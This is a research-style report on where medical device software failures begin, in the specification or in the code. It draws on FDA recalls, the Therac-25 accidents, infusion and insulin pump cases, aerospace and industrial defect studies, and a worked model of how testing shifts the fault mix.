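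Software failed in about 24% of the 70 recalls. But 12 of the recalls concerned passive products, such as disposable equipment and pump components. Among the 58 recalls of active equipment, software failed in 29%.

The FDA itself attributed far fewer of the recalls to software. Its cause code was "software design" for six of the 70 recalls and "software manufacturing or software deployment" for one. At least ten of the 17 software failures must therefore have been filed under other codes, most likely "device design", which the FDA used for 28 recalls. This supports the suspicion that counting by the software codes leaves out many software faults, at least in machines where software and hardware work closely together.

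Gao and colleagues describe the 17 cases by their symptoms, such as wrong instructions, error codes, communication errors and unexpected shutdowns, so it is unclear how many began in the requirements. A pump might shut down because of a programming error, or because it was correctly following a requirement to stop in a situation where stopping was dangerous. The 15 alarm failures they counted are even harder to classify, because the possible causes they mention include a failed detector and a lack of maintenance as well as a software fault. Ten were alarms that did not sound when they should have, and five were false alarms.

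### Faults at the user interface

Four of the six operator problems in that study concerned the pump's controls, and the researchers counted them separately from software failures. But on a modern pump, software controls what each key does and what the screen shows. Such a case could be counted as a software fault, a hardware fault or a nurse's mistake, depending on the classification, and there is particular reason to suspect the requirements.

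Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *A Generic User Interface Architecture for Analyzing Use Hazards*, examined the software for entering numbers into infusion pumps. The team included two FDA scientists. They started from the harm, a dose that is too large or too small, and worked back to the user errors that could lead to it, then to the software features that could cause each error. Their sources included adverse event reports, earlier studies of commercial pumps, and workshops with manufacturers and clinicians. They found 60 potential design errors.

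One pump displays 0.9 as ".9", so a nurse who overlooks the point reads a number ten times too large. Another shows the last programmed value instead of the current one, and a third prompts for the total volume when it is waiting for a rate. The team calls all three design errors, but if the specification never required a zero before the decimal point, the code that prints ".9" is correct and the earliest mistake is the missing requirement.

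Other interface faults begin in code. The same researchers mention key bounce, in which the pump registers a single key press more than once, and which a defect in the code that handles key signals can cause. A nurse who presses 5 once and gets 55 has entered a wrong dose, just like one who misreads ".9". A recall notice with only the phrase "incorrect programming of the pump" could describe either error.

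Several researchers argue that meeting a specification is too low a standard for medical devices. Curzon, Blandford and colleagues write in *Safer Interactive Medical Device Design* that the design should also help prevent users from making mistakes. *Unreliable numbers*, an article on number entry errors, points out that the program handling the numbers may be correct even though nobody has analyzed the user interface as rigorously.

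Masci, Oladimeji and colleagues did such an analysis in *Using PVSio-web to demonstrate software issues in medical user interfaces*. They built mathematical models of safety concerns and used them to examine nine commercial devices from six manufacturers. They found 30 design issues that could lead users into error and possibly harm patients. But the method depends on comprehensive safety requirements that an analyst can verify, such as one about the leading zero, according to *A Hazard Analysis Method for Systematic Identification of Safety Requirements* by Masci, Zhang and colleagues.

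The 60 potential errors and the 30 issues were found by looking for problems in particular products, so they can't be used to estimate what share of recalls or injuries such faults account for. They do show that marketed devices contain many faults of a kind that ordinary verification tends to miss. *User Interface Software Errors in Medical Devices* (2019) used American recall data to study the same problem. Anyone classifying recalls has to rely on the recall description for what a hazard analyst can learn from the device itself.

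### Whether two experts would agree

All of these classifications rest on judgment, so a second expert might have chosen differently. Neither Wallace and Kuhn nor Gao and colleagues report how often independent readers agreed on a recall's class.

This is common in research on software failures. *Reflections on Software Failure Analysis* (Amusuo, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 52 published studies of software defects. Several authors analyzed the data independently in only 19 of them. Just one study reported using an established method of root cause analysis, a structured procedure for tracing a failure to its origin. Forty-two did not reuse an existing set of categories, so their percentages are hard to compare. Even when two studies used the same label, "semantic bugs", they reported very different shares, and the later one acknowledged that the two definitions might differ.

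Most of the 52 studies dealt with open-source programs, and only two dealt with embedded systems, which include most device software. Researchers studying open-source software can read the code and its full history of changes, but readers of recall notices have neither, so their judgments are probably less certain.

Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two coders. It is calculated as (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>), where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Amusuo and colleagues measured their own consistency on 20 of the papers and got a kappa of 0.763, which they describe as substantial.

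The correction for chance matters a great deal when one label is rare. If two people each label a random 4% of the recalls "requirements", they will agree on about 92% of the recalls, almost always because neither used the label, and their kappa will be 0. A high rate of simple agreement about requirements faults would therefore be poor evidence that anybody can identify them.

Good agreement would not make the labels correct. If two coders both put doubtful cases under logic, they may reach a kappa near 1, but the 4% will still be a minimum. Wallace and Kuhn write in a footnote to the 1999 report that failure descriptions are hard to fit into a published classification unless the people who wrote them had used it. Such a scheme may work for engineers who are finding and fixing the fault, but it is only a guide for someone who reads about the fault years later.

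Amusuo and colleagues also object that most published "root causes" are not root causes. In their example, the immediate technical cause is a mismatch between hardware and software, but the mismatch may result from poor documentation, which may in turn result from the company having no rules for documentation. By this standard, even a missing requirement is an intermediate step, and the root cause is whatever led the company to miss it, such as never having consulted a nurse. The objection is fair if the aim is to improve a company's management. To decide between better requirements and better programming, however, researchers need only find the earliest stage of development that went wrong, provided that everyone classifying the faults stops at the same stage.

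In *A Use Error Taxonomy for Improving Human-Machine Interface Design in Medical Devices*, Silva, Masci and colleagues call for a unified way to classify incidents involving user error. A common scheme would make studies easier to compare, but it could not recover information that the manufacturer left out of the recall notice. Researchers classifying recalls could handle these gaps by recording every stage of development that fits a description. The silent monitor alarm would then count as "requirements, design or code", and a mistyped constant as "code". The total for specification faults would be a range, which would be wider if the descriptions left more out.

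## Investigated accidents and recalls with known causes

A recall notice rarely shows where a fault began, but after a few serious accidents, investigators obtained company letters, regulators' memos and court testimony, or reproduced the failure themselves. One way to sort these cases is to ask whether code that perfectly followed the written specification would have prevented the harm. If so, the fault was in the design or the code; if not, the specification allowed the harm. In the best-documented case, the Therac-25, correct code would have prevented deaths, but so would a safeguard that the manufacturer had left out.

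### Fast typing and the Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a machine that treated tumors with either electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients are known to have received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from FDA documents, lawsuits and other records.

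On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a patient for an electron treatment of 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose). She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up to change it to "e", and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed "beam ready", but when she started the treatment, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, about 90 to 140 times the prescription. The patient died five months later. A second patient at the same hospital received an overdose on April 11, after the same kind of edit, and died within three weeks.

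After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription.

The Therac-25's program ran several tasks at once, which exchanged information through shared variables. Leveson and Turner describe how the tasks fell out of step:

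1. The operator entered the prescription with "x". When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, the program marked data entry as complete.
2. One routine read the prescription and set the beam's operating parameters for X-rays.
3. The same routine began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. The program checked for edits during this wait, but it cleared the flag that controlled the check after the first of several short delays. It then missed any later edit.
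4. Within the eight seconds, the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen. A separate task moved the turntable, which holds the equipment that shapes the beam, into the position for electrons.
5. The first routine found data entry marked as complete and moved on. The beam parameters were still those for X-rays, and no part of the program compared them with the position of the turntable.

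This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order or timing of events. Clearing the flag too early was an implementation fault, but letting several tasks share variables without proper coordination was a design fault.

AECL seems to have had little written specification for the software. In 1986, an FDA reviewer noted an "apparent lack of documentation on software specifications and a software test plan". But any sensible specification would have required the beam to match the prescription on the screen, and code that met it would have prevented both deaths.

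A change AECL made for operators' convenience also contributed. According to *The Operator Interface*, which accompanies the investigation, operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long. AECL then let them copy existing values by pressing return, so they could complete the form with a quick series of key presses. This met the operators' request but also made it easier to finish an edit within the eight seconds.

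### A check that the software sometimes skipped

A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, on January 17, 1987. Before treatment, the operator could rotate the turntable to a position where a light showed the area the beam would hit. The software had to confirm that the turntable had left this position before allowing the beam to start.

A setup routine added 1 to a variable each time it ran, and any nonzero value triggered a check of the turntable. The variable was a single byte, with a maximum value of 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. Leveson and Turner explain that the operator pressed the "set" button just when the variable was zero. The machine produced a full-energy electron beam without the target that converts electrons to X-rays or the scanning that spreads the beam.

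This was an implementation fault, since AECL had clearly intended the check to work every time. AECL corrected it by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value. Testing was unlikely to reveal the fault, because a tester who pressed "set" at random moments would have triggered it about once in 256 attempts. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours but, when questioned, said this meant 2,700 hours of use.

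The software faults behind the other three accidents are unknown. An FDA official thought that an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985 probably had the same cause as the one in Yakima.

### The missing hardware protection

The same data-entry fault existed in an earlier machine, the Therac-20, where it injured nobody. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students practiced on the Therac-20, and after hearing about the Tyler accidents, traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. Independent circuits in the Therac-20 kept the beam from turning on, but AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25 and did not duplicate all of the older hardware protection.

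| | Independent hardware protection | Protection mainly by software |
|---|---|---|
| Data-entry fault present | Therac-20: blown fuses, no injuries | Therac-25: two deaths in Tyler |
| Data-entry fault absent | No overdose from this fault | No overdose from this fault, but other faults, such as the one in Yakima, can still cause one |

The deaths in Tyler required both the data-entry fault and the lack of independent protection. The same was probably true in Yakima, where a hardware interlock on the turntable could have kept the beam off.

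The thin documentation suggests that AECL had no written requirement that a single failure must not cause an overdose. If so, the missing protection was a specification fault. If AECL did have that requirement, its engineers made a design fault by violating it.

AECL had analyzed the danger in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from a dangerous event to the failures that could cause it. AECL assigned a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup> to it selecting the wrong mode, but justified neither number. It left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and seems to have counted only hardware failures. The analysis therefore gave no reason to require protection against faulty software.

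AECL's calculations also misled hospitals. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It then claimed that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff in Yakima later cited this claim to explain why they had not recognized an overdose there in December 1985.

### Extra digits and stopped infusions

Fu's examples include two infusion pump failures that also raise the question of what the manufacturer had specified. In one, key bounce made a pump read 20 mL as 200 mL, and the overdoses killed or injured patients. In the other, a buffer overflow shut down a pump and led to a patient's brain death.

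The key-bounce software violated the specification if the pump was required to enter one digit for each key press. If the specification didn't mention repeated signals, the software may have met it by accepting every signal from the keypad. Fu classifies the case as a human factors problem, although the nurse may have pressed the right keys. Even with the bounce, the pump could have prevented some overdoses by refusing an unusually large dose or asking for a second confirmation.

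Keypad problems still occur. In November 2023 the hospital TBRHSC warned its staff that pressing "8" on an infusion pump might enter both "8" and the neighboring "0" (*Baxter Corporation, Novum IQ Large Volume Pump*, 2023). The memo calls this a keypad malfunction, which could be a fault in the hardware, the software or both.

The buffer overflow is easier to classify. Fu cites a 2007 report about a three-channel Baxter Colleague pump, which can deliver a different fluid through each channel. That year Baxter recalled 4,500 newly upgraded Colleague pumps after 16 serious injuries. The Silver Sheet's *Class I recall for Colleague pumps* attributes the injuries to a buffer overflow that occurred when the pump handled a combination of "intensive" commands. The same fault probably injured the patient in the report Fu cites. Code that carried out the commands correctly would have kept the drugs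 flowing.

But the specification may have made the consequences worse. According to the FDA's recall notice (2007), the pump sounded an alarm and stopped all three channels when the error occurred. Baxter may have required this as a safe response to an internal error, but for a patient who depends on a continuous infusion, stopping every channel can be more dangerous than continuing at the last confirmed rate. The notice does not state whether Baxter intended the shutdown.

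### Software that accepted dangerous instructions

Another of Fu's cases involved an implanted drug pump whose programming screen had ambiguous labels for hours and minutes. A clinician set the interval between doses to 20 minutes instead of 20 hours, so the pump delivered the drug at 60 times the intended rate. The patient passed out while driving, crashed and later died. The software ran as programmed, so correct code would not have helped. Clearer labels or a limit on the rate could have prevented the death, but the manufacturer would first have had to include them in the device's requirements.

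The overdoses at Panama's National Oncology Institute in 2000 and 2001 are harder to classify. Staff used a planning program to calculate how long to treat each patient, taking into account the metal blocks that shield healthy tissue. The program allowed at most four blocks. To use a fifth, staff began entering several blocks as a single shape. The program accepted the shape without a warning but could calculate a treatment time about twice the correct one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which investigated in 2001, identified 28 overexposed patients and found that staff had not checked the new method by hand.

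Correct code would have prevented the overdoses if the specification required the program to reject any shape it could not handle. But the program may have met its specification if that covered only blocks entered one at a time. Staff should have tested their new method, but the manufacturer could have expected some users to look for a way around the four-block limit.

### Recalls from 2023 to 2025

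FDA notices for recent recalls describe failures in some detail but often leave out their origin. One example is the 2023 recall of a phone app for controlling the Omnipod 5 insulin pump. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, the app ignored a decimal point if it was the first character in a dose, so a user who typed ".2" would see 2 units, and ".20" could become 20. Unless the user noticed the error before confirming, the dose could be 10 to 100 times too large. The recall covered 28,919 devices and involved two reported injuries.

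Insulet, which makes the pump, almost certainly intended the app to read decimals correctly, so this looks like a coding fault. Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023) states that the company's own controllers ran version 1.0.91 and did not have the problem. The FDA lists versions 1.1 to 1.2.3 as affected, so a software revision probably introduced the fault. It is unclear whether that revision's specification mentioned numbers that start with a decimal point.

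Two more recalls in 2025 involved number entry in the Omnipod's iPhone app. In May, the FDA recorded that the app did not recognize a comma as a decimal separator if the user had changed the phone's regional settings, so 0.1 units could become 1. Insulet may never have considered that combination of settings. In September, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025), pressing a number while holding a finger on the entry field to magnify it could enter the digit twice. All three recalls have the same cause code, "software design".

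Tandem's recall of its t:connect app involved many more reported injuries. The iPhone app displays information from an insulin pump and gives users limited control over it. Version 2.7 could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra Bluetooth communication drained the pump's battery. If the pump shut down, insulin delivery stopped. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 224 reported injuries and no deaths as of April 15, 2024. Tandem's first update may not have fixed the problem for every user, and the company released another in August.

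These injuries would not have happened if the app had not crashed, or if the pump had protected its battery from excessive communication with the phone. It is unclear from the notice why the app crashed or whether Tandem had set any limit on the power that the connection could use.

The third company, Philips, runs a service that collects heart recordings from patients at home. Between July 2022 and July 2024, some recordings of abnormal heart rhythms never reached the technicians who should have reviewed them. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* mentions reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem. One step in the software's analysis had been disabled, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024).

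The FDA's cause code for this recall is "use error", although Philips describes the problem as a software configuration issue. A count of recalls with software cause codes would therefore miss it. The record does not show who disabled the step or why. The code may have worked as specified with the step off. If so, the specification lacked a requirement for an alert when the step was off, or for a regular comparison of the recordings received with those reviewed.

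### The argument for better requirements

Fu and Leveson both consider requirements the main source of dangerous software failures. Leveson (2017) goes further in *The Therac-25* and claims that nearly all software accidents result from flawed requirements. On this view the Therac-25 is an exception, and Leveson and Turner call it "fairly unique" because it involved coding errors.

The best argument for this position is that a requirement aimed at a hazard can protect patients from many faults, including faults nobody has found. Correcting the Therac-25's data-entry fault would not have fixed the counter overflow, and AECL was still revising its plan to correct the first fault when the second injured a patient in Yakima. AECL later added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse of dangerous radiation. According to Leveson and Turner, it protected against a wide range of hardware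 failures and software errors.

Fu recommends requirements that describe the result for the patient, such as "stop delivery if dose exceeds patient's prescription". A requirement that pressing the start button begins an infusion describes only a function, and a pump can meet it while delivering a fatal dose. Leveson adds that nobody can judge whether software is safe without considering the machine it controls, since the same faulty code was a nuisance in the Therac-20 and deadly in the Therac-25. Leveson argues that most standards for safety-critical software nevertheless concentrate on whether the code meets its requirements. Fu similarly criticizes IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical device software, because it does not cover the requirements themselves.

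All this is a strong case for putting more effort into requirements, but it doesn't show that most accidents begin there. Better requirements can also prevent harm from faults that began elsewhere.

The evidence for "nearly all" is also weak. Leveson's article includes no count of accidents, and Fu cites an earlier book by Leveson for the claim, so the two sources are not independent. Fu's table gives one example for each of six stages or aspects of engineering, so it cannot show which kind of failure is most common. Even the Therac-25, the most thoroughly studied case, can be classified as either a specification or an implementation failure. Fu's table lists it under requirements because of the missing documentation, while Leveson and Turner emphasize that the accidents involved coding errors.

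These accidents are also a selected group, known because they were severe, because victims sued or because someone like the physicist in Tyler kept investigating. When a safeguard works, as it did in the Therac-20, the same coding fault may only blow a fuse, and few people will write about it. Missing safeguards will therefore be common among famous accidents even if most device faults are coding errors. This could help explain how Leveson's claim can be consistent with the 4% of recalls that Wallace and Kuhn attributed to requirements. The pattern partly reflects how harm occurs, because patients are hurt when safeguards are missing, but a handful of severe cases cannot show what share of harm involves missing safeguards.

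### Judging requirements with hindsight

After any accident, an investigator can write a requirement that would have prevented it. For the buffer overflow, the requirement might be that the pump must keep infusing under every combination of commands. If such requirements count as missing from the specification, every accident has a specification fault, and it is trivial to claim that nearly all accidents have one.

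Hindsight can also make a failure look like a coding fault. All three Omnipod failures violated the broad requirement that the app use the number the user typed. An investigator who assumes that Insulet had this requirement will find three coding faults. One who looks for a specific requirement about commas or magnified fields may instead conclude that requirements were missing.

A reasonable reply is to count a requirement as missing only if a hazard analysis at the time could have identified the need for it. The Therac-25 case meets this standard, and the evidence all predates the deaths in Tyler. Earlier machines had independent protection, and AECL's fault tree included the wrong energy and the wrong mode. In June 1985 a physicist in Georgia asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it, and its engineers said it could not. That September a consultant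 to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to measure the turntable's position, and in November a Canadian radiation authority asked for more hardware interlocks.

*Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes a later study in which AECL treated any combination of software faults as a single event and examined what would happen to the machine, without asking how the faults might arise. The study identified four potentially hazardous subsystems that AECL's existing correction plan did not cover. AECL did this work after the accidents, when it had good reason to distrust the software, but the method did not require knowing the particular faults, so the analysts could have used it without predicting the race condition.

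The table applies both questions to the cases. Several answers are judgments, because the manufacturers' specifications are not public.

| Case | Would code that met the specification have prevented the harm? | Could the manufacturer have foreseen the need for another safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler and Yakima | Yes, under any sensible specification | Yes |
| Pump with buffer overflow | Probably | Unclear |
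| Pump with key bounce | Only if the specification covered repeated signals | Probably |
| Implanted pump with ambiguous time fields | No | Probably |
| Panama planning program | Only if the specification covered invalid shapes | Probably |
| Omnipod 5, missing decimal point | Probably | Probably |
| t:connect app | Yes | Unclear |
| Philips monitoring service | Probably not | Probably |

If each "probably" in the table is right, two to four of the eight cases are specification faults by the first question alone, depending on what the specifications for the key-bounce pump and the Panama program covered. If every foreseeable safeguard that was absent counts as a missing requirement, the number rises to between six and eight, depending on the two unclear cases. The eight cases are not a random sample, so neither range can be used to estimate the share of all accidents caused by specification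 faults. But the difference shows how much the count depends on whether an investigator asks what started the failure or what could have stopped it.

The word "could" still leaves room for argument, since a very thorough analysis might foresee almost anything. Evidence from before the accident makes the judgment less arbitrary. For example, Fu's source for the key-bounce case is a 2010 FDA document, so by the time of the Baxter keypad problem in 2023 and the repeated Omnipod digits in 2025, manufacturers had good reason to require that each key press enter only one digit. To say the same of the manufacturer of the pump in Fu's example, an investigator would need evidence that predates the pump's design.

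## Defect records from other safety-critical industries

Unlike Wallace and Kuhn, researchers in other industries have often had development records or help from the engineers who fixed the fault. In spacecraft and industrial control, they traced many dangerous failures to requirements. At one business software company, by contrast, about 68% of defects originated in coding and less than 4% in requirements. Both results can be right, because testing removes coding faults more readily than specification faults, so the proportions depend on when the faults are counted.

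### Dangerous errors in spacecraft software

*Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines 87 software errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, two NASA space probes. All the errors had potentially significant or catastrophic effects, and engineers found them late in development, during integration and system testing.

For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake led to it, and what weakness in the development process made that mistake likely. For example, a program might contain a wrong limit because a programmer misunderstood how a sensor behaves, and the programmer might have misunderstood because the hardware team never wrote it down. A recall notice would usually mention at most the wrong limit.

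In about half of the errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software had the necessary function but performed it incorrectly. In others, it omitted an operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or used a wrong value in a condition. The rest were interface faults, in which the software interacted incorrectly with other components. Lutz found that interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, and that the main cause of all the other types was a failure to recognize or understand a requirement. Descriptions of the errors alone could therefore lead a reader to blame the programmers wrongly.

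A programmer can misread a clear requirement, so not every such failure is a specification fault. However, nearly half of the errors in recognizing requirements involved a missing requirement.

Lutz also found that these errors tended to originate in inadequate requirements, while less dangerous errors from the same projects more commonly began in design. If the same is true of medical devices, Wallace and Kuhn's recalls, which involved no deaths or serious injuries, would understate the role of requirements in the most dangerous failures.

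The study also shows that testing can catch specification faults, since engineers found all 209 errors before they could endanger a mission. Engineers who run the real parts together may notice dangerous behavior that no document mentions, but they don't notice all of it. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) write in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers on spacecraft and similar projects continue to discover requirements after deployment.

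Experts at Lockheed Martin reached a similar conclusion when they investigated why software on many spacecraft programs was late or defective. They expected a handful of root causes but found 130, according to slides published by NASA (2013). A participant writes in an article for NASA (2013) that most of the 130 came from inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, rather than from coding errors. This evidence is weaker than Lutz's because it doesn't separate requirements from design, and because it counts causes rather than defects, so a cause that produced a hundred defects has the same weight as a cause that produced one.

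### Accidents in industry and aerospace

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analyzed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) uses the same analysis as its 1995 first edition. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the incidents, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. Changes after the system entered service caused 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%.

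The 44% figure represents 15 of 34 incidents. Even if these were a random sample, the true share could be between about 29% and 61%. They were probably not random, since HSE wanted case studies showing that straightforward precautions could have prevented accidents. Control systems also include hardware, and changes made in service can introduce either kind of software fault. A specification may be classed as "inadequate" because it never called for a backup device, even if something else started the accident. The same ambiguity makes the Therac-25 hard to classify.

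*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by NASA software specialist Prokop, reviews 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. Prokop judged that additional code could have averted 22 of the incidents (40%). Only ten (18%) involved traditional programming errors, such as race conditions and typing mistakes. One incident is in both groups and 24 are in neither, including several where operators sent a bad command or engineers loaded wrong data.

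The 40% figure for missing code may include some implementation faults, because a programmer can overlook a sound requirement and Prokop did not investigate why the software was written as it was. Deciding that code was missing also relies on hindsight. In 2007, the computers of F-22 fighter aircraft crashed when the planes crossed the international date line. Prokop asks whether anyone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem. Prokop still judged that the F-22's developers could reasonably have known about it, but thought that developers could not have known about the problem in 16% of the incidents.

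Three of the 55 incidents involved medical devices: the Therac-25, the planning software behind the overdoses in Panama, and, in 2020, Alaris infusion pumps. Prokop did not class any of them as cases of missing code. But the Panama program lacked a check that would have rejected shapes it could not handle, so another analyst could easily have classed it as one.

MacKenzie's *Computer-related accidental death* (1994) covers fatal accidents in many fields and groups them under physical causes, software error and human-computer interaction. MacKenzie acknowledges that the data are incomplete and concludes that design defects alone rarely cause these deaths. Several things usually have to go wrong, including how people and organizations use the computer. The categories do not separate specification faults from coding faults, so even a complete count would not show what share of deaths began in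 the specification. For example, a death listed under human-computer interaction could have begun with a missing display requirement, as with the implanted pump whose hour and minute fields were ambiguous.

### A company where coding errors dominate

*Learning from Past Mistakes* (Garousi, 2026) analyzed defects at a company that develops web-based systems for government, finance and healthcare. The random sample covered 374 fixed defects from six systems between 2024 and 2026. The engineers who fixed the defects had recorded the origins of 253 of them. An AI model inferred the origins of the other 121 from the engineers' notes, and Garousi checked each answer. Some defects had more than one origin, so the origins total 389.

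| Origin | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 265 | 68% |
| Requirements and user-interface design | 15 | 4% |
| Database design | 11 | 3% |
| Deployment, configuration, installation and maintenance | 61 | 16% |
| Other, including test errors, user errors and external systems | 37 | 10% |

A manager who had not helped develop the categories reclassified 55 of the defects without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels agreed in 80% of cases, with a kappa of 0.76. Most disagreements were between neighboring categories, such as back-end code and databases, so they hardly affect the comparison between coding and requirements.

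The labels may still overcount coding errors, because an engineer who has just fixed a program may describe the problem in terms of the code. In one of Garousi's examples, the form for a new document stayed open after the user saved it, so pressing "Save" again created a second copy. The company recorded this as a coding error, and an engineer fixed it by sending the user to a different screen after the first save. If no requirement covered a second press, the code may have met its specification.

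The software also differs from that of a spacecraft or an infusion pump. It handles documents, payrolls and searches, and its developers know this environment well. They don't have to predict how a sensor will behave in unusual conditions or how a patient will respond to a drug. A duplicate document is a nuisance that the company can usually correct. Garousi's sample includes defects of every severity, while Lutz selected the dangerous ones.

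The two kinds of study also count defects at different stages. Garousi's sample includes defects that testers caught before release and defects that clients reported later. HSE and Prokop mostly studied failures of systems already in use, after testing had removed many of the original faults.

### How testing changes the mix

Suppose developers introduce 100 specification faults and 400 coding faults, and testing against the specification removes 50% of the specification faults and 95% of the coding faults. The software would then still have 50 specification faults and 20 coding faults.

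| | Specification faults | Coding faults | Specification share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Removed by testing | 50 | 380 | 12% |
| Released | 50 | 20 | 71% |

Specification faults make up 12% of the defects in this project's test records but 71% of those found in the released product. Both figures are correct, because they count defects found at different stages. A similar difference in when defects were counted could explain why coding errors are prominent in Garousi's sample and specification failures in HSE's, although the products and definitions also differ.

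In general, if developers introduce *S* specification faults and *C* coding faults, and testing removes fractions *d*<sub>S</sub> and *d*<sub>C</sub> of them, the specification share after release is

*S*(1 − *d*<sub>S</sub>) / [*S*(1 − *d*<sub>S</sub>) + *C*(1 − *d*<sub>C</sub>)].

Testing multiplies the ratio of specification faults to coding faults by (1 − *d*<sub>S</sub>) / (1 − *d*<sub>C</sub>). In the example, half of the specification faults but only a twentieth of the coding faults escape testing, so the ratio grows tenfold, from 1:4 to 10:4. With a starting ratio of 1:4, specification faults outnumber coding faults after release whenever their escape rate is more than four times as high.

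The next table varies the two detection rates for the same 100 and 400 original faults. Each cell is the share of released faults that are specification faults.

| Specification faults removed | 80% of coding faults removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 38% | 56% | 71% | 93% |
| 80% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 83% |

The specification share is especially sensitive to the detection rate for coding faults when that rate is high. If it falls from 95% to 90%, twice as many coding faults escape, and the specification share drops from 71% to 56%. If the detection rate for specification faults falls from 50% to 45%, the share rises only from 71% to 73%.

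Even aerospace projects do not always have high defect detection rates. Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station on a 2019 test flight because of software problems. Quartz quotes NASA's explanation that the defects were introduced during design and coding and that testing missed them "despite their detectability". For a project like that, the left side of the table may be more realistic.

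The share of released faults that come from specifications can rise without the specifications getting worse. If better testing raises the detection rate for coding faults from 95% to 99%, the specification share climbs from 71% to 93%, but the number of released faults falls from 70 to 54. Removing 80% of the specification faults instead of 50%, with detection of coding faults still at 95%, would leave 40 released faults, fewer than the 50 that would remain if testing caught every coding fault. Whether the extra work on specifications is worthwhile also depends on its cost, which this example does not include.

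The calculation treats every fault as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that half of the 20 released coding faults could seriously injure someone, but only a tenth of the 50 specification faults could. Specification faults would then be five of the 15 dangerous faults, or 33% rather than 71%. Lutz's comparison suggests the opposite, that specification faults are more likely to be dangerous. If a fifth of the specification faults and a twentieth of the coding faults are dangerous, specification faults make up ten of the 11 dangerous faults, or 91%.

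The share of actual injuries could differ again, because it also depends on how people use the product and what other safeguards exist.

### Applying the figures to medical devices

Medical device makers may test less thoroughly than aerospace companies and write poorer requirements. Fu reports a widespread belief among software engineers that device makers neglect well-known methods, and recommends static analysis, which checks code for likely faults without running it. Fu also quotes a US government research report that compared medical devices with aircraft systems and found an "almost complete lack of regard" for specifying requirements in device software.

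Worse specifications raise the specification share of released faults, while weaker testing for coding faults lowers it. Suppose a device maker introduces 200 specification faults instead of 100, along with the usual 400 coding faults, and testing removes 50% of the specification faults but only 80% of the coding faults. It releases 100 specification faults and 80 coding faults, so the specification share is 56%. That is lower than in the original example, although the company wrote worse specifications and released more than twice as many faults. The simple triggers in Wallace and Kuhn's recalls are some reason to expect weak testing.

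Which studies are most relevant also depends on the type of device. An infusion pump or a radiation therapy machine resembles an industrial control system because its software reads sensors and controls physical equipment, so the findings of HSE and Lutz are more relevant to it. Software that stores and displays medical images has more in common with the web systems in Garousi's study, and such products account for many software recalls. But an image assigned to the wrong patient can lead to the wrong treatment, which may be much worse than the consequences of a duplicate document.

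Medical devices also differ from spacecraft in how people use them. Many hospitals may buy the same pump, and nurses with different habits will use it on patients with different needs, so a missing requirement has more chances to cause harm. But the manufacturer also hears from many users and can correct a fault in later versions, whereas the engineers of a space probe may have only one chance to land it.

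The older studies may also be out of date. Engineers built Voyager and Galileo in the 1970s and 1980s, and HSE's incidents predate 1995. Better programming tools probably catch more coding faults now, which would increase the share of specification faults. Software also controls more functions and connects to more systems than it did then, so developers have more interactions to specify. Prokop expects errors in configuration data to become more important, which would reduce the shares of both specification and coding faults.

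For these reasons, neither HSE's 44% nor Garousi's 4% can replace the range of 4% to 77% from Wallace and Kuhn's recalls. The effect of testing is more likely to apply to medical devices, because their makers also test against a specification. The size of that effect depends on detection rates that nobody seems to have published for medical devices.

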